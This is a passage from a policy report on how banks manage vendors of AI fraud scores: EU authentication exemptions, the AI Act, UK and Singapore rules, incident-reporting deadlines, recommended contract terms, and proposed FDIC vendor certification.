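EU payment law normally requires payment firms to use strong customer authentication for electronic payments, checking at least two independent factors, such as a password and a phone. Technical standards from 2018 also require firms to monitor transactions for fraud. The standards let a firm skip the second check on a remote payment if real-time fraud scoring rates the payment as low-risk and the firm's overall fraud rate is low enough.

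| Largest payment that can skip the check | Highest fraud rate for remote card payments | Highest fraud rate for remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| 250 euros | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 500 euros | 0.01% | 0.005% |

These limits reduce what an attacker gains from a false low score. A score of 12 cannot exempt the 4,800-euro payment in the earlier examples from strong authentication, because this exemption stops at 500 euros. The fraudster would need to use a different exemption, such as the one for payees the customer has listed as trusted, or trick the customer into confirming the payment.

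The fraud-rate condition works more slowly, and is too slow to be useful as an alarm. Suppose the hypothetical bank's payments are all remote card payments averaging 100 euros. Normal fraud of 100,000 euros a day is 0.1% of the total, so the bank can exempt payments up to 100 euros. One day of the attack on 50 payments adds less than 0.003 percentage points to the rate over 90 days. If the attack continued every day, the rate would rise to about 0.35%, and the bank would have to stop using the exemption after two quarters above the limit.

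The EU's AI Act places few specific duties on fraud scorers. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A bank could no longer rely on that exception if it also used its fraud score to judge whether somebody could repay a loan. The Act's high-risk category for biometrics also excludes checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, but this would not affect the exception for fraud detection.

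Data protection law may go further and make the scoring vendor share legal responsibility for a decision it had regarded as the bank's. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same argument could apply to a fraud score that leads a bank to refuse somebody an account.

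### Britain and Singapore

British banks must follow binding rules on outsourcing and operational resilience, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) publishes supervisory statements explaining how it expects them to comply. Its outsourcing statement covers audit rights, subcontractors and exit plans, and also applies to important suppliers whose services don't count as outsourcing. Its model risk statement covers vendors' models and, unlike the American guidance, does not exclude generative AI. But the model risk statement applies only to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models, which leaves out most small banks.

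Since January 2025, British regulators have also been able to set rules directly for "critical third parties", suppliers that the Treasury designates because their failure could threaten the financial system. Designation does not relieve banks of their own duties. A fraud-scoring vendor would probably qualify only if a large part of the market depended on it. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank also want better recovery plans from banks, because they fear that advances in AI could cause serious disruption sooner than they had expected.

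The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has binding notices on technology risk and, since December 2024, on banks' outsourced services. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk that would cover generative AI and agents as well as conventional models. The American agencies declined to take this approach in April. A single set of guidelines would suit systems in which an agent acts on a conventional model's score, because the bank would not have to apply separate frameworks to the agent and the model.

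### How quickly a bank must report an incident

Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines than anything else in these regimes. The table lists the main deadlines for financial supervisors. Data protection authorities have separate deadlines for breaches of personal data.

| Place | Who must notify whom | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Bank to its federal regulator | An incident that materially disrupts banking for many customers, or could cause material loss or threaten financial stability | 36 hours after the bank determines that this has happened |
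| United States, federal | Service provider to affected banks | An incident that has materially disrupted or degraded a covered service for four hours or more, or is likely to | As soon as possible after the provider determines this |
| New York | State-regulated firm to the state's financial regulator | Certain cybersecurity incidents, including some at suppliers | 72 hours after the firm determines that one has happened |
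| European Union | Financial firm to its authority under DORA | A major technology incident | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major and 24 hours of becoming aware of it; an update within 72 hours of the first notice; a final report within a month of the latest update |
| Britain | Payment firm, including a bank, to the Financial Conduct Authority | A major operational or security incident affecting payments | 4 hours after detection |
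| Singapore | Bank to MAS | A malfunction or security incident with a severe and widespread effect on operations, or a material effect on customers | 1 hour after discovery, with an analysis of the cause within 14 days |

These notification triggers suit outages better than false scores. In the attack on 50 payments, nothing stops working and few customers notice, so the American bank might not have to notify its federal regulator. The vendor's duty to warn its clients is just as uncertain, because a service that returns 50 wrong answers in a million may not count as materially degraded.

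DORA is more likely to apply. An incident that affects critical services is major if it passes certain thresholds, one of which is a cost above 100,000 euros. Stolen money for which the bank is liable counts towards the cost, so a liability of 250,000 euros would pass this threshold. The incident must also pass a second threshold, such as harm to the integrity of important data, unless it involved a successful malicious intrusion into the bank's systems.

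A bank that waits until it fully understands an incident will miss most of these deadlines. It should decide in advance who classifies an incident and prepare a first notice that lists what the bank does not yet know.

### Terms to put in the contract

DORA has the most detailed list of required clauses of these regimes, but it does not mention signed responses or known-answer probes, or specifically require notice of a new model version. A bank in any jurisdiction therefore has to negotiate the terms that deal with false scores. The figures in this table are starting points for the hypothetical bank, not legal minimums.

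| Term | What to ask for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | 30 days' notice of major changes, with a month of past payments scored by both versions; same-day notice of urgent ones | The bank's thresholds may no longer fit the scores |
| Incident notice | A warning within 4 hours of suspecting false scores or a break-in | The bank can switch to its fallback rules |
| Signed responses | A signature that covers the score, recommendation, time and request | A relay cannot change the reply unnoticed |
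| Test access | A test environment, 300 live probes a day and permission for agreed attacks, with all test data kept out of training | The bank can check the live service |
| Logs | The inputs, score and model version for each request, for 14 months | The bank can find and correct past decisions |
| Subcontractors | A list of every company that can read the data or change the score, including any language-model provider, and 30 days' notice of additions | Two vendors may depend on the same supplier |
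| Audit | A yearly independent report on the systems that train and release models, and a right to inspect after an incident | The bank cannot see these systems itself |
| Fallback support | The previous model ready to use for 90 days, and staff on call at weekends | A bad release does not have to become an outage |
| Exit | Six months of service at the old price, then return or deletion of data | The bank needs time to test a replacement |

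The definition of an incident deserves the most care. Many contracts require notice of a "data breach" or an outage, which doesn't cover a false score. The clause should cover any reason to suspect that scores are wrong, including a coding error like the one at Equifax. It should also apply before the vendor has confirmed the cause, although earlier warnings will mean more false alarms. If the attack on 50 payments is repeated every day, a vendor that waits 72 hours to warn the bank allows losses of about 750,000 euros. A warning after 4 hours would limit them to about 42,000 euros, if the bank then stopped the attack at once.

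Fraud patterns change quickly, so a vendor that had to give 30 days' notice before every retraining would leave its clients with an outdated model. The contract can instead require full notice only for major changes. For example, a change could count as major if it would move more than 0.1% of last week's payments across one of the bank's thresholds, which is 1,000 payments a day at the hypothetical bank. A new input, a new scale or the addition of a language model should always count as major.

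The retention period for logs is 14 months because EU customers have 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. If each record takes two kilobytes, 14 months of records for the hypothetical bank would fill less than a terabyte, so storage cost is not a good reason for the vendor to refuse. Privacy is a better reason, because the logs contain personal details that a thief would want. The vendor could encrypt the logs with a key that only the bank holds and delete them on a fixed schedule.

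A six-month exit period gives a bank time to learn whether a replacement scorer works. The bank can run both scorers side by side for a month, then wait 135 days for fraud reports, since nearly all reports at Ant International arrived within that time. Together these steps take about five and a half months. If the bank is leaving because the vendor is compromised, it cannot rely on the exit period and needs its fallback rules.

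The bank should also check the limit on the vendor's liability, which contracts often tie to a year's fees. At one cent per score, the hypothetical bank pays 3.65 million euros a year. Losses from the attack on 50 payments would reach that amount in 15 days, and the Equifax error lasted 22 days. A higher limit for false scores would give the vendor a stronger reason to prevent them, though it would probably raise the price. To collect the money, the bank would still have to prove that the vendor caused the loss, using the signatures and logs.

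### Why a small bank may not get these terms

A bank with 10,000 payments a day would pay the same vendor only 36,500 euros a year. If the vendor spent 20,000 euros on lawyers and engineers to provide special terms, it would use up more than half of the first year's revenue from that bank. The vendor will usually offer its standard contract instead, and the bank can accept it or look for another vendor.

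Larger banks have the same problem with dominant suppliers. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), which four trade groups published in May, is based partly on a meeting of banks, technology companies and current and former regulators. Participants said banks often could not obtain the information, audit rights or contractual protection they wanted from large cloud and AI companies. Some small vendors fail to provide them because they do not know what banks must ask. The OCC (2025) had already asked community banks about difficulties with contract terms, fees, oversight and due diligence.

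Subcontractors make this harder because a bank has no contract with its vendor's model provider, and may face legal obstacles even in asking to see the vendor's contract with that provider. The trade groups want regulators to confirm that a bank need only check how its direct vendor manages subcontractors. That is realistic for most subcontractors but a weak check on those that can change the score. The bank needs at least the names of those few companies and a promise that the vendor will pass on their incident warnings.

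A small bank that can negotiate only a few terms should prioritize incident notice, notice of model changes and logs, because it cannot replace these with its own work. It can make up for weak audit rights with fixed rules, a second scorer for large payments and, if the vendor permits them, known-answer probes. It can also sign a shorter contract so that it can leave sooner. If the vendor refuses all three priority terms, the bank should not approve large payments based only on that vendor's low scores.

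### Shared certification and dependence on a few vendors

Small banks could also share the work of checking vendors. The FDIC is planning a standards body with banking and technology trade groups, likely to be called the Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization (BISDO). Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) describes a July draft plan in which independent assessors would check vendors against published standards, and banks could look up certified vendors and products in a public register. The scheme would be voluntary, and BISDO would keep monitoring vendors after certifying them.

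One thorough assessment could replace hundreds of questionnaires that individual banks lack the staff to evaluate. If the standard required every certified scorer to sign its responses and report suspected false scores within hours, small banks could also get terms they could never negotiate themselves. The plan is still a draft, and nobody has published a BISDO standard for fraud scoring.

A certificate has limits. LiteLLM's own release pipeline built and signed the malicious version in October, so an assessor's approval of that pipeline a month earlier would have offered no protection. A general certificate also does not cover a particular bank's thresholds, relays or fallback rules. Clark Hill asks whether BISDO would have the expertise to judge the newest technologies, and whether certification would become compulsory in practice.

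If it did, banks might all choose the same few certified vendors. Suppose 100 banks use five vendors, with 20 banks each, and each vendor has a 2% chance of a serious compromise in a year. Compromises would affect two banks a year on average, and each would reach 20 banks. If all 100 moved to a single certified vendor with a 1% chance, the average would fall to one bank a year, but a compromise would reach all 100. Those banks would need fallback rules, extra staff and perhaps a replacement vendor at the same time.

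Certification is still likely to help small banks on balance, because most of them now have neither a proper assessment nor much choice. The standard can reduce the danger by requiring signatures and data formats that let a bank change vendors quickly, and banks can help by keeping a second scorer that does not share the first one's suppliers. Regulators would also need to know how many banks depend on each vendor, which is a reason to keep the requirement for complete inventories that the American proposal would relax.

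### Lighter or firmer rules

The American agencies argue that the 2023 guidance is too detailed and encourages "check-the-box exercises". A bank can spend months collecting a vendor's policies without learning whether the vendor's scores are right. Detailed expectations can also favour established vendors over newer ones with better technology. The trade groups add that examiners apply the guidance differently across regions or teams, and that some treat it as a fixed checklist. Participants in their meeting considered the rules in DORA and Singapore too prescriptive, particularly on subcontractors.

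The trade groups would rather examiners ask whether a bank can detect a problem, contain it and keep operating. The speed of change supports this approach, because a rule written for today's agents could soon require controls that no longer work, and a check before purchase reveals little about a vendor that updates its model every week. The approach is also right for this threat, because a false score with a valid signature can defeat every document check.

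But the same trade groups do not want the detail removed. Banks told the groups that they cite the 2023 guidance when a vendor refuses to hand over information, and feared losing this leverage if the agencies cut the specifics. Four months later, the agencies proposed cutting them. Lighter guidance gives large banks more freedom but can leave small banks with nothing to cite when they negotiate with vendors. One participant cited the exclusion of generative and agentic AI from the model guidance as an example of a change that could do harm.

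The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects directly to that exclusion, arguing that it leaves bankers to work out the risks of agents by themselves while standard insurance policies have large gaps. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks should build their controls around the risk rather than wait for rules. That is good advice for a well-staffed bank, but a supervisor cannot assume that every bank will follow it.

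Neither side has much evidence, and no published study compares false approvals at banks under DORA with those at American banks. The most useful case is the Equifax error, which many lenders probably heard about only after Equifax had resumed sending correct scores. A prompt warning would have helped those lenders, but longer questionnaires would not have.

Most guidance should probably stay flexible, but a few duties should bind the vendors themselves. The law could require a scoring company to warn its clients within hours when it suspects that scores are wrong, announce changes that affect their thresholds, and keep the records needed to correct past decisions. Small banks would have these protections without negotiating for them. American regulators already have some power to examine banks' suppliers under the Bank Service Company Act, which the trade groups suggest as a longer-term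 way to hold vendors accountable. Such duties would raise costs for new vendors, so the law could apply them only to vendors above a certain number of clients or payments.
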